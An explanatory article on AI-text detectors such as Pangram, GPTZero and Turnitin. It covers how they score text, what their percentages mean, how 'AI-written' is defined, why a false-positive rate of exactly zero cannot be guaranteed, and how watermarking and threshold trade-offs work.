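# Why AI-text detectors cannot guarantee zero false positives, and what that means for accusing authors

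## What does an AI-text detector do, and what counts as a false positive?

An AI-text detector is a program that labels a finished text as human-written or machine-written. "Machine-written" here means written by a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which builds text by predicting one word (or piece of a word) after another. Teachers run student essays through detectors, and editors do the same with freelance articles. The best-known commercial detectors are Pangram, GPTZero, Turnitin and Originality.ai. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) traces the research back to 2019, before ChatGPT existed, when researchers built tools to spot the output of GPT-2, an early language model.

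Detectors are often included in the same software as plagiarism checkers, and the two are easy to confuse. A plagiarism checker looks for matching text, so it can show the passage a student copied. A detector predicts where the text came from and has no original to show as evidence.

### A score and a threshold

An AI-text detector is a classifier, which in machine learning means a program that sorts items into classes. It usually computes a score for the text, with higher scores for texts that look more machine-written, and flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

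To measure how well this works, a tester needs texts whose origin is already known. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 human-written and 1,000 machine-written texts through an imaginary detector and gets these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 10 (false positives) | 990 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| Machine-written | 950 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 1,000 |

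The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of machine-written texts that it fails to flag, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the other side of the FNR: the share of machine-written texts that the detector does flag, here 95%. (Many papers call this "recall".)

Vendors often advertise accuracy, the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly. In the table it is 97%. But a detector that caught all 1,000 machine texts and flagged 60 human ones would also be 97% accurate, with six times as many false positives. Accuracy is therefore of little use to someone worried about false accusations. The FPR alone also doesn't give the chance that a flagged text is machine-written, because that depends on what share of the texts checked are machine-written.

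Some detectors, including Pangram and GPTZero, can return a third verdict, "Mixed", for a text that looks part human and part machine. Anyone measuring their error rates then has to decide whether to count "Mixed" as a human or a machine verdict. The research group Epoch AI, which tested three detectors in the versions available in June 2026, counted it as a miss when the passage was wholly machine-written. On machine text that imitated a particular author's style, this gave Pangram a false negative rate of 10.1%. Counting "Mixed" as a detection would have given 6.1%.

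### How detectors compute the score

One family of detectors scores how predictable the words are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word: after "Thank you for your", it gives "time" a high probability and "umbrella" a very low one. A detector can run a language model over a finished text and record the probability of each word that actually occurs. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, the text's perplexity is

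perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. Low perplexity means predictable text. Detection methods based on this idea assume that machine output is generally more probable under a model than similar human writing, according to the survey in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024). The original version of GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text. DetectGPT, an academic method from 2023, makes small changes to a text and checks whether the original is markedly more probable than the altered versions.

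Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, but a low value doesn't prove that a model wrote the text, because people write predictable text too. The Declaration of Independence has low perplexity because language models were trained on it. Technical prose can also have low perplexity because its field has standard phrasing.

The other main design is a neural network trained on labelled examples. To build one, Emi and Spero of Pangram Labs started from about 28 million human documents written in 2021 or earlier. For those they chose for training, they had a language model write a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same topic and of about the same length. Without the mirrors, the network could learn to separate human from AI text by subject or length, which would be useless on new texts.

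This reduced the FPR to a few percent. Pangram's developers then used hard-negative mining, where "negatives" are human documents and the hard ones are those the detector wrongly flags. They ran the partly trained detector over a huge pool of human documents, added the wrongly flagged ones to the training set, each with a new mirror, and retrained the network. They repeated this for as long as the detector kept improving. On documents that Emi and Spero had kept out of training, the FPR averaged across types of writing fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and the FPR for Wikipedia articles fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. A later company post, *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), adds that training also penalises an error on a human document much more heavily than an error on a machine one.

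Outsiders cannot always tell which of the two designs a detector uses. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, while *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a classifier trained on human, AI and mixed texts. GPTZero may well combine the two designs.

In 2026, asking a general-purpose model to judge the text became a competitive third design. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single document and a fixed prompt, with no web access or other tools. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English documents that the researchers trusted to be human, Gemini flagged one and Pangram flagged none. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs. The best current detectors flag ordinary human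 prose very rarely, but they do sometimes flag it. Emi put Pangram's overall FPR at about 1 in 10,000 in March 2025, and *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's model card for a later version, acknowledges a "non-zero error rate".

### What does "98% AI" mean?

Most people who use a detector see a percentage rather than a raw score. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor who pastes in an essay and gets back "98% AI-generated", and asks what the number could be. It could be the probability that a machine wrote the essay, the fraction of the essay that looks machine-written, or just a model's internal score rescaled to look like a probability. Users can't tell which from the percent sign alone, and products differ in what they report.

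Pangram and Turnitin report the share of a text that they flag as AI writing. According to Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), a score of 30% on a ten-page paper means that roughly three pages show the patterns of a language model. The percentage covers both AI-generated and AI-assisted writing, so a high score can include passages a person wrote and a model edited. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines its score as the amount of "qualifying text" that likely came from a language model. UW-Superior's instructor guide, *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, explains that Turnitin scores overlapping segments and averages the results, so 50% does not mean exactly half. Turnitin shows an asterisk in place of scores from 1% to 19%, because false positives are more likely in that range.

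GPTZero, in guidance updated in October 2026, defines its percentage as the model's confidence in the label for the entire text, so "100% AI" does not mean that a machine wrote every sentence. Originality.ai likewise calls its score a confidence signal on its help page *Human-Written Content Flagged as AI*, and warns against reading it as the percentage of words written by AI.

If both detectors worked perfectly on a ten-page paper with three pages pasted in from a chatbot, Pangram would report 30%, and GPTZero would report "Mixed" with a percentage near 100. Both numbers would be correct, even though they seem to contradict each other.

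The meaning of a score can also change within one company. Spero (February 2025) told teachers in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* that a 99% score from Pangram meant 99% confidence that AI had generated some portion of the text. By March 2026, the headline figure was the share of the text attributed to AI. Pangram screenshots from different dates may therefore show different quantities.

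Raw scores are also available, mostly to programmers who connect their own software to a detector. Pangram 3.3 scored each segment from 0 to 1 and used cut-offs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to assign one of four labels: "Human", two grades of "AI-assisted", and "AI". *Pangram 4*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI that quotes the model card, gives the formula for the successor's score as the probability that the segment is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A score of 0.62 could come from a 62% probability of "AI-generated" and 38% of "human", which leaves real doubt about whether a machine was involved at all. It could also come from 30% "AI-generated", 64% "AI-assisted" and 6% "human", which leaves hardly any doubt.

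The probability that a machine wrote an essay depends partly, as Schnell points out, on how common such essays are where the detector is used. A vendor cannot know this for each classroom, so a detector's confidence figure is not necessarily that probability.

### What does "AI-written" mean?

All of this assumes that each text has a correct label. The labels "human-written" and "machine-written" describe how a text was produced, but a detector receives only the text itself. Geng and Poibeau observe that the two kinds differ in how they are produced, but in practice people can judge only the output, where the kinds overlap considerably. For example, a person and a chatbot can both end an email with "Please let me know if you have any questions", and the sentence doesn't show which of them wrote it.

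Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, describes two hypothetical researchers. One has a chatbot construct an argument and accepts it without examining it critically. The other works out the same argument over a long and critical exchange with the chatbot. Both then ask it to write up the argument and get identical wording, so no detector could tell the two apart. Las Vergnas also ran a few trials on Pangram in which unchanged sentences fell into segments with different labels in different versions of a document. The trials were too few and too loosely controlled to give an error rate, but they are a reason not to treat the highlighting on a single sentence as a finding about that sentence.

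Showing that a flag is a false positive requires evidence from outside the text, such as an archived copy from before chatbots existed or a record of the writing session. It also requires a definition of "AI-written", because people use the term in several senses.

The strictest definition counts a text as AI-written if it contains any machine-written words. A looser one requires most of the words to be machine-written. Dycke and colleagues treat both definitions as cut-offs on the same ratio, the number of machine-written words divided by the total. A text is AI-written if its ratio reaches the cut-off. This cut-off defines the correct answer, and is separate from the threshold a detector applies to its score. A 400-word essay with 60 machine-written words has a ratio of 15%. It counts as AI-written if the cut-off is 10%, so a flag is correct, but as human-written if the cut-off is 50%,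 which makes the same flag a false positive.

The choice greatly affects measured error rates. Dycke and colleagues had 99 people write in an editor that logged every edit and every request to a language model, which left 362 usable texts with known histories. When texts less than half machine-written counted as "human", Pangram's FPR on whole documents was 15.5% and GPTZero's was 11.5%. These rates are much higher than Pangram's zero out of 9,687, but the researchers counted every verdict other than plain "human" as a flag. Many of these false positives were therefore probably cases where the detector had correctly detected a machine's contribution.

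Counting words also stops working once a model has edited the whole text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes texts in which a person wrote one paragraph and a model the next from texts in which a model paraphrased a person's writing. In a paraphrase, the ideas are the person's but the model worded every sentence, so no word clearly belongs to either. Thai, Emi and colleagues trained a detector, also called EditLens, to estimate how much a model had changed the original. Asking a model to "fix any mistakes" should produce a low score, and asking it to make the text more descriptive should produce a higher one. Pangram built its version 3 models on this method.

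Other definitions don't depend on the final wording. One is based on who wrote the first draft, so a chatbot's essay remains AI-written even after a student has reworked most of its sentences. Another is based on who had the ideas. Desai and colleagues judge ideas and prose separately, which gives four combinations, including stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's plot. On a sample of such stories, Pangram 4.1 correctly classified the prose as human 96% of the time. That classification would not help a teacher whose rule was "no AI ideas".

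Whether a flag is a false positive depends on what counts as AI text. Suppose a detector flags an essay that a student wrote alone and then ran through an AI grammar checker. The flag is correct if AI text means text with any machine-written words, since the checker added some. It is a false positive if AI text means text for which a machine wrote most of the words, wrote the first draft, or supplied the ideas. Specialists also disagree on the definition. Desai and colleagues found that their benchmarks labeled a human text as AI prose after any pass through a language model, even one that changed a median of 2% of the words, whereas Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. They did not score Pangram on those texts because the two definitions give them different labels.

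Dycke and colleagues tried a rule close to what many universities have, under which a machine-written sentence is acceptable if the writer asked only for language polishing. On the same texts, switching to this rule from one that classed a sentence by who wrote most of it raised Pangram's false positive rate on individual sentences from 34% to 60%, and GPTZero's from 18% to 54%. The detectors had no access to the writer's request, so they could not distinguish permitted help from forbidden help.

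Most published false-positive rates avoid this problem because they were measured on texts that no chatbot could have written or edited, so any flag is a false positive under every definition above. Emi's large test sets predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, and Epoch AI took its human passages from copies archived before 2022.

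## Can any classifier have a false-positive rate of exactly zero?

Yes, a detector that never flags anything has an FPR of zero. Its sensitivity is also zero, so it is useless, but the popular claim that no detector can have a zero FPR is still too strong.

Some useful classifiers have a false-positive rate of exactly zero. A program that sorts whole numbers into odd and even never makes a mistake, because the last digit determines the answer. An essay's words don't identify its author with the same certainty, because a person and a chatbot can write the same sentence.

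A perfect record on existing texts does not guarantee that a detector will be right about new ones. A detector could classify every text written so far correctly by using a lookup table that lists each text with its correct label. But an essay that a student writes tomorrow would not be in the table, so the detector would have to classify it by some other rule, which could make mistakes.

An AI company could build part of such a table by storing everything its models write, then check essays against it. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, point out that this can also flag human writing. If someone asks the model to paraphrase a student's essay, the company stores the paraphrase, and the student's original matches it.

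Academic papers sometimes overstate the claim too. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (Ganie, 2025) argues that perfect detection is "mathematically impossible" because training pushes a language model's output towards human writing, and no detector can do better than chance once the two are statistically identical. That is correct for the limiting case, but it doesn't show that any existing model is close to the limit.

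A detector's false-positive rate is above zero if it would flag even one text that a person could have written.

### The proof

Let H(x) be the probability that a human-written text is exactly x, and let M(x) be the same probability for a machine-written text. H and M each add up to 1 over all possible texts. Nobody knows these probabilities, but the argument doesn't depend on their values.

A detector's FPR is the total of H(x) over all the texts it flags, and its sensitivity is the total of M(x) over the same texts. Probabilities are never negative, so the FPR can be zero only if H(x) is zero for every flagged text. If the sensitivity is above zero, at least one flagged text has an M(x) above zero. A detector can therefore have a zero FPR and a sensitivity above zero only if there are texts that machines can produce and humans cannot.

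Getting rid of false negatives as well takes more. If the detector flags a text x, that adds H(x) to its FPR. If it doesn't flag x, that adds M(x) to its FNR. Every text therefore costs at least the smaller of the two probabilities:

FPR + FNR ≥ sum over all texts of min(H(x), M(x))

The right-hand side is the overlap between human and machine writing. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart they are:

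TV = ½ × sum over all texts of |H(x) − M(x)|

For any two numbers, min(a, b) = ½(a + b − |a − b|). Since H and M each add up to 1, the overlap is equal to 1 − TV. If half of the texts are machine-written, the detector's average error is half of FPR + FNR, which gives

smallest possible average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

A detector reaches this minimum by flagging a text whenever M(x) is greater than H(x). The formula is a standard result in statistics, and Schnell derives it the same way. The error is zero only if TV is 1, meaning no text could come from both sources. Schnell calls this "separate worlds of writing". Better training can bring a detector closer to the minimum but not below it.

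### A worked example

Suppose there are only four kinds of text, and the detector can see nothing except the kind.

| Kind of text | Probability if human | Probability if machine | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Tidy | 0.0999 | 0.30 | 0.0999 |
| Glossy | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The overlap is 0.20, so TV is 0.80 and the smallest possible average error is 10%. To reach it, the detector has to flag tidy and glossy texts, which gives it an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 10%.

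A university would probably find that FPR unacceptable. If the detector flags only glossy texts, the FPR falls to 0.01% and the sensitivity is 60%. That makes it a very good detector for someone worried about false accusations, because a machine is 6,000 times more likely than a person to write a glossy text. But people still write one 1 time in 10,000, so the detector can reach an FPR of exactly zero only by flagging nothing.

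### The bound from 2023

The debate about theoretical limits began with Sadasivan and colleagues' paper. They proved that for any detector at any threshold,

sensitivity ≤ FPR + TV

This follows from the definitions, because sensitivity minus FPR is the total of M(x) − H(x) over the flagged texts, and TV is the largest such total possible.

They then turned this into a limit on AUROC, a common measure of detectors that doesn't depend on the threshold. To find a detector's AUROC, pick one machine text and one human text at random. The AUROC is the probability that the machine text gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every machine text above every human text has an AUROC of 1. The bound is

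AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against FPR inside a square with sides of length 1. Sensitivity can't exceed FPR + TV, so the curve can't enter a triangle in the top left corner whose two short sides have length 1 − TV. The formula gives the area of the rest of the square. In the four-kind example, the limit is 0.98, and the best detector gets about 0.955.

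Even a small overlap between human and AI text can severely limit a detector. Sadasivan and colleagues note that if the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.89, which means they overlap by only 11%, a detector can't have both a false-positive rate below 1% and a sensitivity above 90%.

However, the bound doesn't exclude an FPR of zero. At that FPR, it only caps sensitivity at TV. In an appendix, Sadasivan and colleagues construct a case in which a detector reaches that cap with no false positives, by assuming that the machine writes some texts that have zero probability of being written by a human.

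Suppose that people in the four-kind example never write glossy texts, and that their 0.0001 moves to tidy texts, which now have a human probability of 0.10. TV is still exactly 0.80, but a detector that flags only glossy texts now has an FPR of zero and a sensitivity of 60%. So you can't determine from TV alone whether a zero FPR is possible. That depends on whether a person could have written the texts that the detector flags.

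The bound also gives a minimum for TV from test results, because TV must be at least as large as sensitivity minus FPR. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 had a sensitivity of 97% with no false positives, which suggests a TV of about 0.97 or higher for documents like those.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, but their evidence came from small models. One experiment used artificial sequences of three tokens (words or pieces of words). Another compared four sizes of GPT-2 after merging the whole vocabulary into five groups. Merging made TV possible to estimate, but it could only hide differences between human and machine text. In both experiments, TV fell as the models got larger. That trend doesn't seem to have carried over to the chatbots of 2026, at least when they write ordinary documents without trying to avoid detection. Future models could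 still move closer to human writing.

In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) restates the bound for a university, where each student has a different H and the examiner doesn't know any of them. If the university wants every student's FPR to be at most some limit, the detector's sensitivity can be at most that limit plus the TV between the machine and the student who writes most like it. In Garland's example, the limit is 1% and that TV is 0.05, so the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-written essays.

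Garland concludes that any useful text-only detector must make false accusations wherever human and machine writing overlap. As with the 2023 bound, the inequality alone doesn't prove this, because it allows an FPR of zero when sensitivity is no greater than the distance between human and machine writing. The effect of the bound also depends on how many people write almost exactly like a machine. If 10% of students are within 0.05 of the machine, as Garland supposes, a detector with 80% sensitivity has an average FPR of at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%.

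Garland says these percentages are illustrative, and they look far too high for the best current detectors on ordinary prose. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 97% and an average FPR of 0.01%, which is close to what Pangram's tests suggest. By Garland's formula, at most about one writer in 9,200 can be within 0.05 of the machine. The share could be larger in some groups of writers than in others.

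### Could a person have written any given text?

The argument against a zero false-positive rate depends on a premise about what people could write, which can't be proved mathematically. It is enough to assume that a person could have written at least one of the texts the detector flags. The usual premise, that a person could have written any given text, is stronger than necessary.

"Written" has to mean composed. If someone retypes a chatbot's essay, the essay is still machine-written, so flagging it is not a false positive.

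The premise is obviously true for short texts, since a detector that flags a stock line from an email will sooner or later flag a person who wrote it. It is less obvious for long texts, because the chance that a person would independently write the same 500-word essay as a chatbot is so small that "never" seems a fair description.

Almost every long text is extremely improbable. If a language model gives a 500-word text a perplexity of 20 per word, it gives the whole text a probability of 20⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁵⁰. Essays that people wrote also get probabilities this small, so a text's improbability can't show that no person could have written it. The false-positive rate depends on the total probability of all the texts that the detector flags, which can be much larger than the probability of any one of them.

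It is hard to think of a text that only a machine could produce. An essay containing the phrase "as an AI language model" is probably from a chatbot, but a person could write it as a joke or in an article about chatbots. A better candidate is a text that contains a long code computed with a secret key. Someone without the key could get the code right only by luck. If the code has 256 random binary digits, the chance of guessing it is 2⁻²⁵⁶, which is negligible but not zero.

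People don't type at random, so there may be texts that have zero probability of being written by a person. No experiment can distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ from zero, and no theorem says that every text has a nonzero probability of human authorship. But a vendor that guaranteed a zero FPR would have to show that this probability is exactly zero for every text its detector might flag, and there is no known way to do that. Schnell calls giving human authorship of ordinary prose a probability of zero "an audacious claim".

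For most existing detectors, we can answer the question without considering texts that nobody could write. A detector that has flagged even one human text has a false-positive rate above zero, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram have each flagged at least one.

Another objection is based on how computers produce randomness. A language model picks its words using a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same prompt and seed give the same text, so the texts a model can produce, though very numerous, are only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues report that Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued in 2023 that a person would be extremely unlikely to write one of these texts, so TV is almost 1.

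Sadasivan and colleagues agree that such a list exists but argue that detectors can't use it. Checking whether a text is on it would require the seed, and anyone who wants to avoid detection can choose the seed at random. They prove that a detector with realistic computing time gains almost nothing from pseudorandomness. Even if a detector could check the list, a match wouldn't prove that an AI wrote the text, because the list includes phrases that people also write, such as "You're welcome!"

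It is clearer that a machine could write any text that a person writes. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. If it samples from all of them, it could produce any text, so a detector with a false-negative rate of zero would have to flag everything. In practice, many systems sample only from the more probable tokens, using methods such as top-k and top-p sampling, which *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) mentions in its survey. These methods make some texts impossible for the machine to produce, and a detector could safely leave those unflagged, but they don't make any text impossible for a person to write.

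### What longer texts change

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied to Sadasivan and colleagues. They accepted the bound but argued that it was too pessimistic, because a detector often has more than one sample. For example, someone checking whether a bot runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts.

If the detector sees n independent samples from the same source, the relevant TV is the distance between whole collections of n samples. Chakraborty and colleagues use a known result from information theory:

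TV for n samples = 1 − exp(−n × I + o(n))

Here I is the Chernoff information, a positive number that measures how easy it is to tell the two sources apart, and o(n) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with n. As n grows, the exponential term shrinks quickly, so TV approaches 1 and the smallest possible error approaches zero, but neither reaches its limit as long as some sample could come from both sources.

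The four-kind example shows how fast this can be. With a single passage, the detector caught 60% of machine-written documents and flagged one human document in 10,000. Suppose instead that a document has ten passages, each independently rambling, plain, tidy or glossy with the same probabilities as before, and that the detector flags the document if at least three passages are glossy. It then catches 98.8% of machine-written documents and flags about one human document in 8 billion, a rate that isn't zero but is too low for any university to notice the difference.

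Chakraborty and colleagues also worked out how many samples a detector needs. To reach an AUROC of A, the number is at least of the order of

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A))

where TV is the distance for a single sample. If TV is half as large, the detector needs about four times as many samples. (Ghosal and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but the formula is an inverse square.) The theorem applies to any AUROC below 1. As A approaches 1 the required number grows without limit, so no finite amount of text gives a perfect score. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%.

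*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) gives a similar formula for the text length needed to reach a particular FPR, for detectors that average a score over all the tokens in a text. In the paper's simulation, one such detector needed about 300 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts with an FPR of 1%. By the formula, it would need about 620 tokens for an FPR of one in 10,000 and about 930 for one in a million. For an FPR of zero, the formula gives an infinite length.

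Janga and Zhan also tested three real detectors that use word probabilities without training on labelled examples. With the FPR held at about 5%, the best of them, Binoculars, caught 10.5% of 10-token machine-written passages and 59% of 200-token ones. These detectors are much weaker than the best commercial ones, but the results clearly show that longer passages are easier to detect.

These results depend on how independent the samples are. Sadasivan and colleagues objected that sentences in one document are related, and that a teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment several times. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem that allows for related sentences. It assumes that the sentences in a document fall into groups, such as one per topic, and depend on each other only within a group. The detector then needs more text, but still a finite amount for any AUROC below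 1.

That leaves out a kind of dependence that matters a great deal for accusations. A person's habits run through everything they write. In the four-kind example, I assumed that each human passage independently had a one in 10,000 chance of being glossy. Suppose instead that one person in 10,000 always writes glossy prose and nobody else ever does. All ten passages in that person's document are then glossy, and the detector flags it. The FPR is one in 10,000 for ten passages and would be the same for a thousand. More text removes false positives caused by bad luck, but not those caused by a person consistently writing like a machine. Real false positives are probably a mixture of the two.

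Machine-written text can also contain stretches that look human, which makes detection improve more slowly as the text gets longer. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) bounds the chance of a misleading result. The bound shrinks exponentially with the length of the text, but the exponent is multiplied by (1 − α)², where α is the human-like share of the machine text. If half of a chatbot's sentences are indistinguishable from human ones, a detector needs about four times as much text for the same bound. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) likewise finds that the number of sentences needed for detection rises with this share.

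### Guarantees and watermarks

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee about false positives. The guarantee is always for an FPR chosen in advance, which can't be zero if the detector is to catch anything.

Janga and Zhan use a method called conformal calibration. The tester runs the detector on, say, 1,000 human-written passages of about the same length as the text being tested. The tester then counts how many of those passages score at least as high as the text, adds 1, and divides by 1,001. The detector flags the text if the result is no greater than the chosen false-positive rate. If the text is human-written and comes from the same mix of writing as the 1,000 passages, the probability of a flag is at most the chosen rate.

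The smallest result this calculation can give is 1/1,001, so if the tester chooses an FPR of zero, or even 0.05%, the detector never flags anything, like the useless one described at the start. A lower rate requires more human passages, and no finite number is enough for a rate of zero. The guarantee also covers only the mix of passages as a whole. At 50 tokens, one of Janga and Zhan's detectors had an overall FPR of 4.9%, close to the intended 5%, but a threshold set on the mix gave FPRs of 13.2% on Wikipedia passages and 0.8% on news.

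Watermarks work differently, because the AI company changes how its model writes. In the version by Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, the company uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens in a text and check whether there are too many. The detector calculates

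z = (number of green tokens − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

where n is the length of the text and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. It flags the text if z is above a threshold.

In a 200-token text with half of the vocabulary on the green list, a person who doesn't know the list would use about 100 green tokens on average. Zhao and colleagues suggest a z-score threshold of 6, which a text of this length passes with 143 green tokens. If each token were an independent coin toss, about one human text in two billion would reach 143. The real chance is higher for repetitive writing, because a repeated token has the same colour each time. Either way, a person can pass the threshold by accident.

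Zhao and colleagues have a theorem titled "No false positives", but it doesn't guarantee an FPR of zero. For any text written without knowledge of the key, the theorem gives an upper limit for z that holds "with probability 1 − α". If the company sets the threshold above this limit, the FPR is below α. The company can make α as small as it likes but not zero, because the limit contains the term log(9/α), which goes to infinity as α approaches zero.

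Even an α of 1% is too strict for short texts. With 200 tokens and equal lists, the theorem requires a threshold of at least 45, but a text of only green tokens has a z of about 14, so a detector using that threshold would never flag a text of this length. This is due more to the cautious constants in the proof than to any weakness of the watermark. When the researchers set thresholds that gave an FPR of 1% on their test texts, the detector caught every unaltered watermarked text.

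Schnell's formula for the smallest possible error also applies to watermarks, since a watermark only moves machine writing further from human writing. Watermarks do have an advantage over ordinary detectors, because their FPR comes from the random choice of the green list and doesn't depend on having a representative sample of human writing. But the company chooses the list once and uses it for many texts, so a person whose favourite words happen to be green has a higher risk of a false positive on every essay until the company changes the list.

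## What does it cost to push false positives down?

The simplest way to lower a detector's false positive rate is to raise its threshold, which removes some flags and never adds any. The removed flags usually include some on machine texts, which the detector then misses.

### The ROC curve

A detector's ROC curve plots its sensitivity against its FPR for every possible threshold. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from wartime radar.) AUROC is the area under this curve. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, and ends in the top right corner, where it flags everything. In the earlier example with four kinds of text, the best detector's curve goes through these points:

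| Kinds flagged | FPR | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Glossy | 0.01% | 60% |
| Glossy and tidy | 10% | 90% |
| Glossy, tidy and plain | 40% | 99% |
| All four | 100% | 100% |

The best possible detector flags glossy texts first because they have the highest likelihood ratios. A text's likelihood ratio, M(x)/H(x), is how many times more probable the text is if a machine wrote it than if a person did. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, shows that for a given false positive rate (FPR), no test has a higher sensitivity than the likelihood-ratio test, which flags the texts with the highest ratios.

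Flagging a text x adds H(x) to the FPR and M(x) to the sensitivity, so a detector with a fixed FPR limit should start with the texts that have the highest ratio M(x)/H(x). The ratio is 6,000 for glossy texts, about 3 for tidy ones, 0.3 for plain ones and 0.02 for rambling ones. If the detector reaches the limit partway through a kind, it has to choose among texts of that kind at random. With an FPR limit of 5%, it would flag every glossy text and half of the tidy ones, and catch 75% of machine texts.

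A real detector can only estimate this ratio. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built one detector from estimates of how often each word occurs in the sentences of human abstracts and of machine-rewritten ones. They combined these estimates into a likelihood ratio for each sentence, as though words occurred independently. At an FPR of 1%, this detector caught a median of 92.9% of the rewrites from 23 models, compared with 99.9% for a neural network trained on the same texts. The lemma guarantees the best result only if the probabilities are right, and words in real sentences are not independent.

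### Two bell curves

Suppose that a detector's scores for human texts follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and that its scores for machine texts follow another bell curve with the same spread but a higher mean. Let d be the distance between the two means, in standard deviations, and let the threshold be t standard deviations above the human mean. Then

FPR = 1 − Φ(t)

FNR = Φ(t − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score here, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other use of the score beats a simple threshold. The table gives the share of machine text that the detector misses.

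| FPR | Threshold t | Missed if d = 3 | Missed if d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 54% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 76% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 96% | 11% |

If the mean scores of human and machine text are 3 standard deviations apart, cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.01% makes the detector miss three quarters of machine text. If they are 6 apart, the detector misses only about one machine text in a hundred after the same cut. A stricter threshold only moves a detector along its ROC curve, whereas a better detector has a higher curve, with more sensitivity at every FPR. Neither detector can have an FPR of zero, because the tail of a bell curve never reaches zero.

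The detector with d = 3 has an AUROC of 0.98, but a high AUROC can hide poor performance at low FPRs because it averages over all FPRs, including ones that no university would accept. Nakajima and Mizuno found this with RADAR, an academic detector. On abstracts rewritten by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, RADAR had an AUROC of 0.898 but caught only 17% of them at an FPR of 1%. Two bell curves with that AUROC would have given 30%. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, especially at the extremes, so the table illustrates the trade-off but can't predict how much machine-written text a particular detector will miss. Machine-written mathematical proofs are also hard to detect. In *SnapJudge* (2026), the best of the simple classifiers caught 30.8% of them at an FPR of 0.1%.

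### Policy caps

In 2024, some detectors could not reach a low false positive rate (FPR) at any useful threshold. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on a benchmark of over six million machine texts. ZeroGPT could not get its FPR below 16.9%, while Fast-DetectGPT got down to 0.88% and Originality.ai to 0.62%. Most of the others detected far fewer machine texts as their FPR fell.

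To compare the detectors fairly, Dugan and colleagues tuned each threshold to an FPR of 5% where they could. At that rate, Originality.ai, the most sensitive of the 12, caught 85% of machine texts that nobody had altered to avoid detection. Emi and Spero pointed out the same year that without a fixed FPR, a detector can appear to catch more machine text because it flags more of everything. The detectors of 2024 are out of date, but researchers still compare detectors at a fixed FPR.

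Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, turned this comparison into a method for institutions. An institution chooses a "policy cap", the highest FPR it will accept. It then sets each detector's threshold to keep the FPR within the cap on a sample of human writing, and compares how much machine text each detector misses. The detectors are compared at the same cap rather than the same threshold because each company scales its scores differently, so a threshold of 0.5 means different things for different detectors.

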